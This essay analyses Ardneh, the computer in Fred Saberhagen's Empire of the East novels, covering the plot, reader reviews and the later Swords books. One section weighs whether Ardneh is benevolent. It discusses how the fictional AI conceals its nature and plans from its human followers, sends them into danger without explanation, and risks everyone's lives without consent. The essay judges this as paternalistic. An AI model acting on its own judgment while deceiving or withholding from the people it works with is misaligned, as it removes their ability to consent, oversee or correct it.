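# Ardneh, the benevolent computer in Fred Saberhagen's Empire of the East

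## The trilogy and the computer that stopped a nuclear war

Ardneh is a fictional computer in *Empire of the East*, a trilogy of science-fantasy novels that the American writer Fred Saberhagen published between 1968 and 1973. The name is an acronym for Automatic Restoration Director, National Executive Headquarters. In the story's distant past, ARDNEH stops a nuclear war by altering the laws of physics. This alteration, called the Change, disables most machinery, lets magic work and fills the world with demons. Long afterwards Ardneh, by then conscious, guides a human resistance against the tyranny that has grown up in the altered world. It finally brings the tyranny down but is destroyed in doing so. Saberhagen plainly meant Ardneh as a friend of humanity, although the Change that saved people from the war also created the demons, their worst enemies.

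Saberhagen (1930–2007) came to fiction from electronics. According to the critic John Clute's *Fred Saberhagen* (The Independent, 2007), Saberhagen served in the US Air Force, worked as a technician at Motorola from 1958 to 1962, edited for the Encyclopaedia Britannica from 1967 to 1973 and then wrote full time. The Ardneh novels all date from his Britannica years, though he remains best known for the berserkers, his life-destroying machines.

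### Three novels and a rewritten omnibus

*The Broken Lands* came out in 1968, *The Black Mountains* in 1971 and *Changeling Earth* in 1973. (The checklist in SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred* gives 1969 for the middle book, but the entry's main text and Saberhagen's copyright notice both give 1971.) Baen reissued the third novel in 1988 as *Ardneh's World*. Gary Gygax, co-creator of Dungeons & Dragons, put *Changeling Earth* and no other Saberhagen book on the reading list in his *Dungeon Masters Guide*. Castleport's *Changeling Earth by Fred Saberhagen* (2026) traces Gygax's enthusiasm for the novel to a similar list from December 1976.

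In October 1979 Ace published the three novels in one volume as *Empire of the East*. Saberhagen's web page for the book carries a notice that parts of the work had appeared earlier "in substantially different form". According to *Pulp Science Fantasy Library* (2026), an article on Grognardia, a blog about older fantasy and role-playing games, he revised the three loosely connected instalments to read as one narrative.

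Any claim about what happens in the story therefore has to specify the version. Two reference works, Minor's *Empire of the East by Fred Saberhagen* (2019) and Brians's *Nuclear Holocausts*, a bibliography of atomic war in fiction, cover the omnibus. *Dr. Simon Reads Appendix N Part Twenty Two* (2025) goes through the story volume by volume, and Castleport reviewed a copy of *Changeling Earth* that did not indicate it was part of a trilogy. These sources disagree on some important points about Ardneh, and the revision may partly explain why.

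### The world as Rolf finds it

The story opens among people who know nothing of ARDNEH's origins. Rolf, a young peasant with an untapped gift for machinery, joins the Free Folk, the local guerrillas, after soldiers of the Empire of the East kill his parents and carry off his sister. The guerrillas' enemy in the first book is Ekuman, a provincial governor. In the second it is Ekuman's superior, the viceroy Som the Dead, and in the third it is the Emperor, John Ominor, who, according to Dr. Simon, has a man impaled for amusement.

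Magic is ordinary in this world, and SF Encyclopedia calls it "a learnable technique". Wizards study it, prepare their invocations and take professional risks. The West tends to use elementals, which are spirits of natural places and forces. Castleport singles out a prairie elemental that slows pursuers by making the plain seem wider than it is. The East's wizards summon and bind demons, which is more powerful and much more dangerous. The rebels also get help at night from giant talking owls, and the Empire has flying reptiles that hunt by day.

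Old machines survive as relics and half-legends. The most important in the first book is the Elephant, which the Free Folk know as a mythical beast. Rolf finds it and learns that it is a tank, its flank still marked with an elephant emblem and the number of an armoured division. In the second book, pilotless flying machines called Valkyries carry wounded soldiers to a lake whose fluid can heal even the beheaded. The giant Draffut, Lord of Beasts, oversees the healing.

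Ardneh first appears as a legendary name of this sort. In the omnibus, an old man dying under torture speaks to Ekuman in Ardneh's voice, as the one "who rides the Elephant, who wields the lightning", and promises to kill him neither by day nor by night, with neither the wet nor the dry. The terms come from a Hindu myth in which the god Indra kills the demon Namuci. Ekuman works out from an old document that the names also match when read backwards, with Ardneh becoming "Hendra" and Ekuman "Namuke". A first-time reader has good reason to take Ardneh for a god or a story that rebels tell each other.

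Sources disagree about how long ago the old world ended. Worlds Without End's synopsis of *Changeling Earth* sets the action fifty thousand years from now. Minor puts it "centuries" after the disaster, and Goodman Games, which publishes a licensed role-playing sourcebook for the setting, says "thousands of years". On any of these figures, people have forgotten the cause, which Saberhagen doesn't explain until the third novel. Castleport, who had not read the first two, found the revelation "somewhat unearned" without them.

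### How the Change happened

ARDNEH's full name describes its job. Its builders expected a nuclear war and wanted a machine to direct the country's restoration afterwards. Dr. Simon adds that the healing lake and Draffut came from the same period and planning, so ARDNEH was one part of a larger recovery effort. It was also part of the American system for responding to a nuclear attack, and in that role it controlled a very unusual defence.

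When the attack came, ARDNEH set off a change in physical law that made nuclear explosions impossible. The change spread outward as a front. It was supposed to be temporary. Presumably the old laws would return once the danger had passed, and restoration could then go ahead with working machines.

The enemy, on the other side of the world, used a similar device, and a second front spread towards the first. Either device alone would have interrupted the world's normal physics only temporarily, but when the two fronts met they combined, and the combined effect did not fade. Saberhagen treats this as a premise and does not try to derive it from real physics. The plot depends on neither side having foreseen the combination. This is a very Cold War kind of accident, in which each superpower secretly builds the same safeguard without allowing for the other's.

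Grognardia describes the origin a little differently. It says that both sides had computers that could manipulate physical law for military ends, and that these computers "inadvertently" triggered the Change at the height of a devastating war. The two versions are compatible if "inadvertently" refers to the permanent remaking of the world, which nobody intended. ARDNEH meant to suspend nuclear explosions for a while.

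The remaking affected far more than bombs. Most technology stopped working, and magic began to work. Grognardia compares this with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a sufficiently advanced technology would look like magic, and notes that Saberhagen reversed the idea by having technology literally become magic, which later generations take for the natural order. In the second book, Rolf and a magician use a summoned spirit, a Djinn of Technology, to produce a fleet of balloons. New beings also appeared, including elementals and demons, and the computer that had set off one of the two waves became conscious.

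### Orcus and the other demons

Saberhagen explained the origin of demons in *Swords' Bible*, a fact sheet he wrote for other authors contributing stories to a later series in the same world. Each demon began as an act of violence, sometimes a nuclear explosion and sometimes a lesser act, that was in progress when the Change occurred. The Change turned it into a creature with a mind and appetites.

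The powers of the resulting demon seem to depend on the violence that went into it, and Orcus, the strongest, was a nuclear bomb. The Change reached the bomb at the instant it was exploding. No bomb could explode behind the front, and this one would have finished exploding if the front had arrived later. Dr. Simon places the bomb between the two competing waves. Its fireball never finished expanding, and the energy persisted as a living thing.

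The demons described in the fact sheet show traces of their origin. The approach of one can make an unprotected person physically ill, which may be an echo of radiation sickness. Demons swallow people and spend a long time in what Saberhagen calls psychic "cud-chewing", the most painful fate a human being can suffer. Each demon keeps its life in a physical object, which may be far away and as harmless-looking as a woman's hair, and no wizard can kill the demon without learning where its life is hidden.

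Besides preying on people, Orcus eliminated its potential rivals and founded and ruled the Empire of the East. Eventually its human second-in-command, John Ominor, tricked it and took the throne. Ominor and his chief wizard, Wood, imprisoned the demon in a magical dungeon, and the tyranny continued under human rule. The Empire that kills Rolf's parents therefore originated with a bomb that ARDNEH's defence only half stopped.

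### The tank that should not run

The British critic Dave Langford pointed out a hole in this scheme when he reviewed the omnibus for *White Dwarf* in 1984. He enjoyed the book, but his one quibble was that if the third part's account of the Change is right, the "atomic dreadnought" that Rolf digs up in the first part ought not to work. This vehicle, the Elephant, is nuclear-powered, and Brians remarks on the "surprising ease" with which Rolf masters it. A law of nature that forbids atomic explosions and cripples most other technology should surely have disabled it.

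The books give a partial answer. The Change evidently disabled most technology but left some of it running. Dr. Simon notes that the Elephant's weapons no longer function, so the Change disarmed the tank but spared its engine, leaving Rolf with something closer to a battering ram. The Valkyries also still fly, the lake still heals, and Ardneh is itself an enormous piece of old hardware.

A sympathetic reader could go further and distinguish reactors from bombs. In a steadily running reactor, each atom that splits causes one more to split on average, so the output stays level. In a bomb, the number of splitting atoms has to multiply over and over within about a millionth of a second. An alteration that damped runaway reactions could in principle leave steady ones unaffected.

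This explains why the tank's engine still works, but not why some of the other machines work and others fail, so Langford's complaint is still partly justified. The order in which Saberhagen wrote the books probably explains the inconsistency better than any physics does. *The Broken Lands* appeared in 1968, five years before the novel that accounts for the Change, and he may not have settled the details by then. He could have fixed the inconsistency when he rewrote the trilogy for 1979, but it was still noticeable in the rewritten version, which is the one Langford read.

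### Averted or fought

Readers of the trilogy disagree even about whether the nuclear war happened. Dr. Simon considers it "largely averted". Brians writes of a "postholocaust world", though he also says the defences blocked the warheads. Minor places the story after "a nuclear holocaust", and Goodman Games advertises a world changed by "the ashes of nuclear fire". Grognardia describes a devastating war and, a few paragraphs later, a computer that prevented global nuclear destruction.

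Saberhagen states in the fact sheet that some of the demons, including Orcus, began as nuclear explosions. If so, bombs were already going off when the Change arrived. The Change cut the war short, so "averted" is too strong, and "holocaust" may wrongly blame the bombs for the ruins. A civilisation that lost most of its machines overnight would have collapsed even if few of its cities had burned, and its descendants, living under feudal lords with no memory of engines, would look much like the survivors of an all-out nuclear war. The Change itself probably caused some of the devastation that readers attribute to the bombs.

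The accounts also differ over when Ardneh acquired a mind. Grognardia describes an artificial intelligence that existed before the Change and "intervened" to prevent destruction, which sounds like a decision. Minor says the computer became sentient only after the holocaust. In *Swords' Bible*, Saberhagen himself describes a "benignly programmed computer" that owed its sentience to the Change, just as the demons owed their existence to it. This is a summary he wrote as background for a different series, not a scene from the novels, but it deserves the most weight because he created the world. Grognardia and Minor may both be right, since a machine can be intelligent, in the sense of handling a complicated task well, before it is aware of anything.

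If, as in Saberhagen's version, the wave woke the computer, then the computer was not awake when it launched the wave, and a program carrying out its instructions stopped the war. The enemy's front could hardly have woken Ardneh earlier, because Ardneh was inside its own expanding front from the start and the two fronts met somewhere else.

### Was it a benevolent act?

The defence itself can reasonably be called humane. Making nuclear explosions impossible disarms everybody, including ARDNEH's own side, and saves the enemy's cities too. A counterattack would have protected one country by killing the people of another. The effect was also meant to be temporary, so the design gave nobody a permanent hold over the world.

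The harm was still enormous. Most machinery was lost, demons plagued the world, and a demon founded an empire that humans thought worth keeping. The planners intended none of this, which partly excuses them, but how far depends on whether they should have foreseen it. They could not inspect the enemy's device. But in an arms race where each side tended to build what the other built, it was strange to deploy a defence that rewrote physics on the assumption that only one would ever exist. The alternative was a full nuclear exchange, which might have left no one alive, so most readers will probably accept the bargain, bad as it was.

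Stopping the warheads does not by itself show that Ardneh was benevolent. If the machine had no awareness at the time, the goodwill in the act belonged to the people who wrote its program. The enemy's device also suppressed nuclear explosions and had an equal part in making the Change permanent, so by that standard it would be benevolent too.

The Change seems to have given things minds in keeping with what they already were. An exploding bomb became Orcus, a creature that delights in destruction, and a computer built to help people recover became Ardneh, which wanted to help them. On this reading, they differ because human engineers made them for different purposes, and Ardneh's kindness is real but inherited, as a person's may be. The war could not test that kindness because Ardneh did not yet have a mind. The evidence for a benevolent will has to come from what Ardneh did after it woke,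 when it faced a world of demons and had to weigh its own survival against that of others.

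## How Ardneh guides the resistance and dies to defeat the Empire

For most of the trilogy, nobody in the West knows what Ardneh is. It works through people by sending them visions and promptings, and readers have to judge it largely by what those people do. Its influence begins in the first pages, with a prisoner who dies using its name.

### The voice in the dungeon

In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, soldiers have caught an old man asleep in a hut in the swamps. Ekuman's two wizards, Elslood and Zarf, spend the night trying to break him by magic. He fights back, chained at the bottom of a pit, and at one point makes a torturer's knife fly out of its sheath and into the torturer's throat. Towards dawn he finally speaks, telling Ekuman that he is Ardneh, that Ekuman is killing only one "avatar", and that he will live on in other human beings and kill Ekuman in the end.

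This wrongly makes Ardneh sound like a god that moves from body to body, but it describes fairly well how Ardneh operates, since the death of one agent does not stop it. According to Minor, the leader before Rolf (presumably this old man) was told to find the Elephant but died before he could. The task then falls to Rolf.

The word "Elephant" catches Ekuman's attention, though the threat does not alarm him. His wizards have divined that his rule will fail unless he controls whatever the word refers to. Elslood traces the rest of the speech to the myth of Indra and Namuci, in an Old World book. Indra kept to his strange terms by killing the demon in the morning twilight with sea foam, where Namuci had hidden his soul, thinking it safe. Ekuman jokes about such a fragile demon and relaxes, missing the importance of the method. Ardneh later beats a much stronger demon in a similar way, by finding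 the one gap in its protection.

Zarf also warns Ekuman that the Elephant is probably a work of engineering, and that divination may not be able to locate it. The same limitation protects Ardneh, the Empire's main enemy, for years, because Ardneh is a machine and the Empire searches by magic. A reader's review of *Changeling Earth* on LibraryThing points out that nobody in the East can determine what Ardneh is, since it is not a demon, an elemental or a man.

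### Rolf, Chup and the gem

Ardneh's first success comes through a tank called the Elephant. In Minor's account, Ardneh's inspiration awakens Rolf's talent for machinery on the day that Ekuman's daughter Charmian is to marry Chup, a neighbouring lord. The Free Folk attack with the Elephant, defeat Ekuman and wreck his fortress. Charmian escapes, and Chup, who has lost the use of his legs, becomes a beggar.

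Chup is a harder case than Rolf because he starts out on the side of the East. In the second book, a demon heals him and directs him to Charmian's refuge in the Black Mountains, where she is scheming against the viceroy, Som the Dead. Som orders Chup to prove his loyalty by feeding Charmian to a demon. The order disgusts Chup, who goes over to the West and later, inspired by Ardneh, kills the demon. His conscience was evidently not Ardneh's doing, since he had already changed sides when Ardneh made use of him.

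Other people also help defeat the demon. Dr. Simon credits Rolf's sister Lisa with a useful part, and Stanley Wheeler, in a 2025 review of *Empire of the East*, credits Draffut, whom Rolf wins over to the West. These accounts probably describe the same victory. The hunt for the object that holds the demon's life runs through the second book, so several people could each have done something essential. The campaign also does serious damage. Water from the healing lake kills Som, but the fighting ruins the lake and the flying machines that served it. Som had been using the machines to return dead soldiers to his army, but they were part of the old recovery effort, and the West loses them for good.

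In the third book the Emperor, John Ominor, decides to find and destroy Ardneh. Ardneh responds by sending for a gem held by Charmian, who is now travelling with the High Constable, Ominor's military commander. According to Mark's Goodreads review of *Ardneh's World*, Rolf, Chup and the wizard Loford get into the Constable's rooms at a caravanserai to look for it. Rolf then has to carry the gem to a place he has never seen. Catherine, one of Charmian's maids, whom Charmian has cursed, goes with him. Flying reptiles hunt the pair across the desert while Chup and other Western soldiers harass the enemy as a diversion. During the fighting, the Emperor's chief wizard, Wood, captures Chup.

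### What Rolf finds

Rolf's journey ends at an ancient bunker, where he learns that Ardneh, whom the Free Folk have been following almost as a god, is an enormous computer. The jewel he has risked his life for is one of its parts, a power unit that makes it much stronger. Rolf has a feeling for machines, which makes him the right person to install the unit. Because Ardneh cannot move or repair itself, he also carries out repairs and improvements under its direction.

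Ardneh also tells Rolf and Catherine about its construction, the war and the Change. It has now lost much of its mystery and some of its authority, because people can question a computer's purpose more easily than a god's.

According to Minor, Ardneh's goal is to help people regain their lost technology "without becoming dependent on it". Avoiding dependence makes sense because the old world fell when its machines stopped, and people who relied on machines in the same way again would be just as vulnerable.

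But this aim seems at odds with Ardneh's own role. The West already depends on a machine for its strategy, and Rolf crosses a desert because Ardneh wants him to. If Ardneh won the war and stayed on as adviser, people might never learn to manage without it, however good its advice was. Its death removes that risk. Whether this was one of Ardneh's reasons is open to interpretation, but its plan fits its stated aim better than survival would have.

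### The plan against Orcus and Ominor

The West cannot win an ordinary war because its commander, Duncan, has the smaller army and weaker magic, and the Empire is gradually wearing him down. Ardneh's plan involves the only being in the world as strong as itself, the demon Orcus, who is still locked in a dungeon.

The East begins the release. Wood wants to use Orcus against the West and plans to loosen the demon's bonds by torturing Chup to death. Dr. Simon picks out the image in Wood's mind of Chup's life as a lubricant for the lock and hinges of the demon's cell. Wood presumably expects to keep some control over Orcus, but he loses it. Chup survives, and Orcus escapes completely with Ardneh's help. The gaming site Vintage RPG, in its post on *Empire of the East*, goes further and says Ardneh wanted the East to release Orcus so that Orcus would destroy Ardneh. That reading comes from the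 separate novels, not the 1979 revision, but it fits the rest of the plan.

Orcus has good reason to hate Ominor, who tricked it out of its throne, but it decides that Ardneh is the greater danger and attacks Ardneh instead, even though Ardneh rescued it. The two are so evenly matched that neither can kill the other. This probably explains why Ardneh went to such trouble over the gem even though it intended to die. Without the gem's extra power, Ardneh might have lost too early and in the wrong way.

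Orcus, a demon, cannot destroy Ardneh by force, but it has one advantage because Ardneh cannot move. It orders the Eastern armies to converge on Ardneh's hidden hardware and destroy it by hand. Duncan's troops defend the site. When their position becomes hopeless, Ardneh tells Duncan to retreat, and Rolf and Catherine leave with what remains of the Western army.

The Eastern soldiers then take the installation piece by piece, smashing its components as they go. From outside, this looks like total defeat. Orcus realizes what is happening and tries to flee, but Ardneh uses its remaining strength to hold the demon in place. Once the soldiers have disabled enough of the machine, the Change weakens and Orcus turns back into the nuclear explosion it came from. The blast destroys the army of the East and kills Ominor.

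### Why Ardneh had to lose

Orcus is a bomb that the Change stopped halfway through exploding. Ardneh could not overpower it, but could let the explosion finish by removing the Change, which Ardneh's own hardware was evidently still helping to maintain. Some summaries make this sound like a duel in which both fighters die. Minor correctly writes that Ardneh battles Orcus and "both are destroyed", but leaves out how one death causes the other.

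Ardneh's plan would have failed if Ardneh had survived intact, because the destruction of its components weakened the Change, and the weakened Change killed Orcus. This differs from the sacrifice of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. He expects to die, but his plan would work just as well if he somehow lived.

The plan could work only if the Change gave way before Ardneh lost hold of Orcus. Every component the soldiers broke brought the Change closer to giving way, but presumably also left Ardneh less able to hold Orcus. Had that hold failed first, Orcus would have escaped and Ardneh would have died for nothing.

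One likely reason Ardneh did not simply switch itself off is that Orcus was not its only enemy. Ominor had already overthrown the demon once and the tyranny had carried on as before, so killing only one of them would have left the other in charge. Ardneh needed the demon, the Emperor and the army all in one place, and they wanted to reach Ardneh more than anywhere else. Dr. Simon remarks that much of the story is about evil people destroying themselves, and the ending is a literal example. The East tries to unlock the cell, marches to the bunker and breaks the machine that has been keeping the bomb from exploding.

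Sources differ on how much of the Change Ardneh's death undoes. The LibraryThing reviewer says that Ardneh "reverses the Change". Grognardia says only that some of its consequences reverse, which fits the later books better, since magic still works in them. A partial reversal also makes sense within the story, because it took two devices to make the Change permanent and Ardneh's death would have removed the contribution of only one. In Minor's summary, the survivors conclude that neither magic nor technology is evil in itself and that they need a balance between the two.

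In its last act, ARDNEH made at least one nuclear explosion possible again, a grim irony given that its first great act was to make such explosions impossible.

### Is "benevolent" the right word?

The first argument against calling Ardneh benevolent is that it hides things from the people it guides. Ardneh lets the West go on thinking of it as something like a god until Rolf reaches the bunker. It also sends people on dangerous errands without telling them the purpose, so they can't judge the risk. For example, Wood captures Chup while he is covering for a delivery of computer parts.

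Some of this secrecy was necessary. The trilogy opens with an interrogation, and a wizard could try to extract anything a Western agent knew. The final plan was even more vulnerable, because Orcus would never have ordered the attack if it had known that destroying Ardneh would also destroy Orcus, and a single informed prisoner could have revealed this. The risk justifies hiding the plan more than it justifies Ardneh's godlike reputation, since Ardneh could perhaps have told its closest followers that it was a machine without telling them how it meant to die. But the East's ignorance of what Ardneh was had kept it safe for a long time, and any follower who knew could have given the secret away.

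The treatment of Duncan's soldiers is more troubling, because they fought to defend a position that Ardneh intended to lose. A real defence may have been necessary to convince Orcus, and Ardneh did call the survivors off, but any who died before the order came died delaying an outcome Ardneh wanted. Some might have volunteered anyway if they had known, but they did not get the choice.

Releasing Orcus put far more people at risk. Orcus had founded the Empire, and if Ardneh had lost control, Orcus would have been free and Ardneh gone. Wood's own attempt to open the cell makes Ardneh a little less blameworthy, because Ardneh may only have hastened something that was already likely. Even so, Ardneh risked the lives of everyone on Earth without asking anyone's permission. The blast also killed an entire army, including some soldiers who had probably done terrible things and others who had probably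 had little say in being there. The original defence against nuclear war, by contrast, had spared both sides.

However, Ardneh seems to have wanted nothing for itself. Orcus and Ominor both fought to rule. Ardneh had followers who would have obeyed it after the war, but it chose a plan that would destroy it, and it ordered its defenders out before the end. Although it let others sacrifice a good deal, it did not leave the greatest sacrifice to them, as a manipulator usually would, but took the one part of the plan that nobody could survive.

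"Benevolent" is therefore a fair description of Ardneh's aims, but its benevolence is paternalistic. It acts for people's good according to its own judgement and tells them only what they need to know. Much of this is excusable because the war is desperate, but it would be harder to excuse in peacetime, when Ardneh would have time to explain and no wizards would be listening.

Neither Minor nor Grognardia explains why Ardneh cares about people. Minor reports its goal, and Grognardia describes its intervention and its guidance of Rolf. Saberhagen attributes the concern to Ardneh's builders with the phrase "benignly programmed", but this does not settle whether Ardneh, once awake, ever considered wanting something else.

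Saberhagen may have worried less about the morality of Ardneh's secrecy than some readers do. When Rand asked about his approach in *Simply Fred Saberhagen* (1997), he answered that his characters confront moral questions but that he did not "set out to teach moral lessons". He wanted readers to keep reading to find out what happened next. Ardneh's secrecy serves that purpose well, since explaining the plan in the first chapter would have given away the plot of all three books.

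### What readers make of the ending

Opinion on the ending is divided, and the complaints are mostly about the people around Ardneh. Russ Allbery, who reviewed the omnibus in 2007 after loving it as a teenager, found it satisfying to watch Ardneh "outthink everyone". But he thought the third part was a weaker story because it opens with a tedious desert chase, delivers its history in "wads of exposition" and sidelines the characters for most of its length. He preferred the second part, where Chup has a believable change of heart.

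In a 2026 review, Castleport similarly objects that the final battle loses force through a "sense of its inevitability" once the stakes are clear, and that the protagonists have little left to do except plug in electric cords. Mark, on Goodreads, thought the West seemed certain to win for most of the book. Then the East seemed certain to win, until the last reversal showed that Ardneh had intended its own defeat all along. He did not find these turns compelling, partly because he never came to care about the characters.

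Dr. Simon, by contrast, was never quite sure that the good side would prevail. Derek, another Goodreads reviewer, started with the third book by accident and still called its ending one of the more "poignant and satisfying" he had read lately. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2021) gave the omnibus five stars and praised its continual shifts of plot. Charles, also on Goodreads, disputed the idea that the humans do nothing. He thought Charmian "really saves the day" and found her relationship with Chup the most complex in the series.

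Allbery and Castleport are probably right about Rolf, though, and their complaint is closely related to the moral one. Ardneh plans so far ahead that the people around it have few real decisions left to make, which makes them less interesting as heroes and Ardneh's treatment of them uncomfortable. Once the explosion ends Ardneh's planning, the survivors have to work out for themselves what to do with magic and machines together. Ardneh leaves a warning, but Charles says later generations ignore it.

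## How Ardneh is remembered in the later books

Saberhagen kept writing about this world for more than thirty years after killing off Ardneh, but he never brought the computer back. In the later books, people remember Ardneh, doubt that it existed, and eventually worship it.

Saberhagen wrote these books out of chronological order. The Books of Swords, a series about twelve magical swords that the gods forge and scatter among humans, began in 1983 and, by the dates in SF Encyclopedia, reached eleven novels in 1994. *Ardneh's Sword* came out in 2006, the year before he died, but its story takes place about a thousand years after Ardneh's battle with Orcus and long before any of the Swords books. *Swords' Bible* puts roughly 50,000 years between Ardneh and the swords. On its page for the novel, the publisher Macmillan calls *Ardneh's Sword* the "critical bridge" between the two series.

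*Ardneh's Sword*, published in 2006, explains where the gods came from and makes Ardneh partly responsible for them. Readers of the Swords books had waited more than twenty years for this explanation. Brentin, who reviewed *Ardneh's Sword* on Goodreads, recalls that Draffut asks who made the gods in the third Swords book. Saberhagen may not have had the 2006 answer in mind when he wrote the question.

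### The search for Ardneh's last gift

By the time of *Ardneh's Sword*, Rolf's adventures have become scripture. Few people still believe the legends, according to Macmillan, though Allbery notes that the facts have faded less into myth than they will have by the Swords books. People call the site of the last battle Ground Zero. The term means the point directly below or at a nuclear explosion, and it is accurate here, though probably few of the people who use it know why.

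Chance Rolfson, a direct descendant of Rolf, is rather tired of hearing about his ancestry. His parents think he daydreams too much, so they send him out with Jervase, a scholar searching the land around Ground Zero for Ardneh's workshop. The workshop supposedly contains a treasure called Ardneh's Sword. Many people expect gold or jewels, while Jervase hopes for knowledge, a sensible guess given Ardneh's aims, but both guesses are wrong.

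Chance acquires a pendant, and two strange children tell him that it is Ardneh's Key. According to the Kirkus review of *Ardneh's Sword* (2006), it turns him invisible when danger threatens. Bandits pursue the expedition to a compound of the Servants of Ardneh, an order of healers and magicians, where Chance meets a young apprentice named Abigail. Everyone takes refuge in a cavern, where a djinn named Zalmoxis helps Chance and a demon named Avenarius threatens him. Both insist that he use the Key to find the Sword. Draffut, who survived the battle a thousand years earlier, comes to help the defenders, but even he can't tell them what the Sword is.

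One Goodreads reader, Richard, gave up on page 234 and was still wondering whether it was a sword at all.

### Suits that make gods

There are a few dozen suits. According to Brentin, whoever puts one on turns into a god, and nearly every minor character has done so by the end of the novel. These are the gods of the Swords books, including Zeus, Mars, Vulcan and Aphrodite. Chance and Abigail walk away.

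Ardneh had developed the suits with a djinn's help as a possible defence against demons, but never used them. Such a defence made sense because destroying Orcus did not get rid of the other demons. A person in one of the suits could presumably fight a demon directly, without first finding its hidden life. The suits also fit Ardneh's wish that people not depend on a machine like itself, since the wearers would do their own fighting.

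The suits are a much more dangerous defence than the Change, though, which at least disarmed everybody. They give enormous power to the few dozen people who happen to be in the right cave at the right time, and nothing seems to make those people give it back.

Josh, another Goodreads reader, complains that Saberhagen reveals the device with "zero fanfare" and explains almost nothing about it. So it is hard to say why Ardneh left the suits unused. The trap for Orcus may have made them unnecessary, or Ardneh may have had doubts about what they would do to the people inside. But if Ardneh had such doubts, it would be odd to leave a working set behind with a key.

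Saberhagen had earlier given a different account of the gods in *Swords' Bible*, his fact sheet for a 1995 anthology. There he says that the collective human unconscious created most of them, and that they cease to exist when people collectively stop wanting them. The two accounts can be combined if the suits give the wearers their power and human imagination determines their form. That would explain why the wearers become figures from Greek and Roman myth and not just very strong people. It would also explain why thousands of years of worship never bring Ardneh back, since belief would not be enough without a suit. But the accounts don't fit together perfectly, because a man who has put on a machine should not vanish when other people lose interest in him.

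Allbery found the origin of the gods "far more interesting and fitting" than he had expected, but could not recommend the novel for that alone. He thought that nothing started happening until halfway through and that the plot was thin enough for a novella. He considered Chance another of Saberhagen's bland, polite teenage heroes, and only Draffut stood out to him. Kirkus Reviews was shorter and harsher, calling the book "Meandering and unsurprising". A commenter on Grognardia thought it was not worthy of the earlier books and believed this was because Saberhagen had barely finished it before he died.

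Ordinary readers have been kinder than the critics. Of the 337 ratings on Goodreads, 55 per cent are four or five stars, though several written reviews are scathing. The reviewer Bookwraiths objected to the ending as a deus ex machina, the Latin phrase for a god who arrives by stage machinery to settle a plot. The phrase fits unusually well here because Ardneh is a computer.

Allbery's mixed verdict seems about right. The idea is good because it follows from earlier events. Ardneh's safeguard against demons unintentionally produces gods when people find it, much as the engineers' safeguard against bombs produced demons in the trilogy. But the novel would be stronger if it had prepared the reader for this before the last few chapters.

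### The White Temple

The White Temple, the healing religion of the Swords books, began with the Servants of Ardneh. *Swords' Bible* calls it "the only widespread religion of real benevolence". The Temple runs hospitals and orphanages and leans towards non-violence but is not strictly pacifist, and some local branches may be corrupt. Its two main rivals are the Red Temple, which worships the sensual gods and sells drink, drugs and sex, and the Blue Temple, which hoards money.

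Brentin identified Benambra, one of the Servants in *Ardneh's Sword*, as the future founder of the Blue Temple, and wondered how someone so preoccupied with gold had ever joined the order. If Brentin is right, the most generous religion in this world, Ardneh's, and the greediest, the Blue Temple, both trace back to the same small group of healers.

The White Temple worships Ardneh as a god. Saberhagen says that in this period Ardneh survives "in many people's minds though not in fact". Artists give it an inhumanly broad and huge face and a hint of machinery in its body, a trace of the hardware that the worshippers have evidently forgotten.

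Many readers have come to the Swords books without knowing their background, and so have met Ardneh as the characters do, as the kindly god of a charitable religion. Grognardia's *Pulp Fantasy Library* (2011) remarks that *The First Book of Swords* looks like mostly pure fantasy to anyone who does not know the background, and one commenter there had read the series as a child without noticing that it took place after a catastrophe. Tillabooks' *Ardneh's Sword by Fred Saberhagen* (2006) warns that casual readers might not realise that the Swords books belong to a larger history.

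Draffut knows that Ardneh was a computer, because he was alive when Ardneh was. Like the Temple, he heals, and his powers almost equal those of the best magical sword for healing. In his prime he stands six metres tall and can fight gods and the strongest demons on roughly even terms, but injuring a human causes him severe psychological trauma. Over tens of thousands of years his powers tend to fade until he is little more than a large dog, which is what he originally was in the Old World. Saberhagen says that most of Draffut's devotees would "vehemently deny" this origin, and they would probably also deny that Ardneh, their other god, was a computer.

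The wizard Wood also survives from the trilogy. He escaped Ardneh's trap, the explosion that killed Ominor, by travelling forward in time, and he becomes a leading villain late in the Swords series.

Woundhealer is the sword that almost matches Draffut. The blade passes through a body without hurting it and cures whatever is wrong, even regrowing a missing limb. By the time of *Woundhealer's Story* (1986), the White Temple has the sword and offers its powers to all pilgrims, according to Publishers Weekly's *Woundhealer's Story* (1986). Prince Mark, the hero of the series, sets out to bring his seven-year-old son Adrian to it, because the boy has been blind and had seizures since birth. Before they can use it, Baron Amintor steals it, hoping to win a new kingdom. In a later book, someone again takes it from a White Temple. Woundhealer is the only one of the twelve swords that still exists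 at the end of the series.

### The gods and their game

The living gods are much less charitable. They are bored, so they decide to forge twelve swords, distribute them among humans and see whose pawns win. Vulcan takes several human smiths as assistants and quenches the blades in their blood. Only Jord survives. Vulcan takes his right arm and gives him a sword called Townsaver in return. The sword later passes to Mark, whom Jord has raised as his son.

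Each sword does one thing better than anything else in the universe. The novelist Dan Wells, in *Power with Consequences* (2016), compares them to computer programs, which follow their rules even to extremes nobody anticipated. Farslayer, for instance, kills anyone its owner chooses, at any distance, but it then stays with the victim, whose friends can pick it up and send it back. In one book, two feuding families send it back and forth until they have more or less wiped out a town in a single night. Townsaver protects the people behind its wielder but not the wielder.

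The gods forgot to exempt themselves from these rules. Farslayer can kill a god as easily as a peasant, and the Mindsword, which compels devotion, works on gods too. As *The Second Book of Swords* (1983) begins, the gods have discovered that the swords in their game can kill them, and they want the swords back. By the start of *The Third Book of Swords* (1984), Hermes, whom they sent to collect the swords, has been dead for four years.

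That opening scene shows how badly the gods manage their own affairs. They meet on a mountaintop before dawn and stand in a rough circle because none of them will concede first place. Every time Zeus tries to step into the middle, the others mutter until he goes back. They have never agreed unanimously on anything, including where to meet. Vulcan taunts Mars about a defeat at the "paws" of a mortal opponent, presumably Draffut.

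Kings, queens and dukes still run the countries, and these gods treat all of this as a game. But a person whom Vulcan wants for his forge has no more choice than a subject of John Ominor had.

### What Ardneh is responsible for

In the later books, people worship Ardneh, a strange result for a computer that never tried to rule and died in a way that made ruling impossible. The result is also disappointing in one respect, because Ardneh had hoped that people would regain their technology and understand machines, but 50,000 years later they still ride to war on animals.

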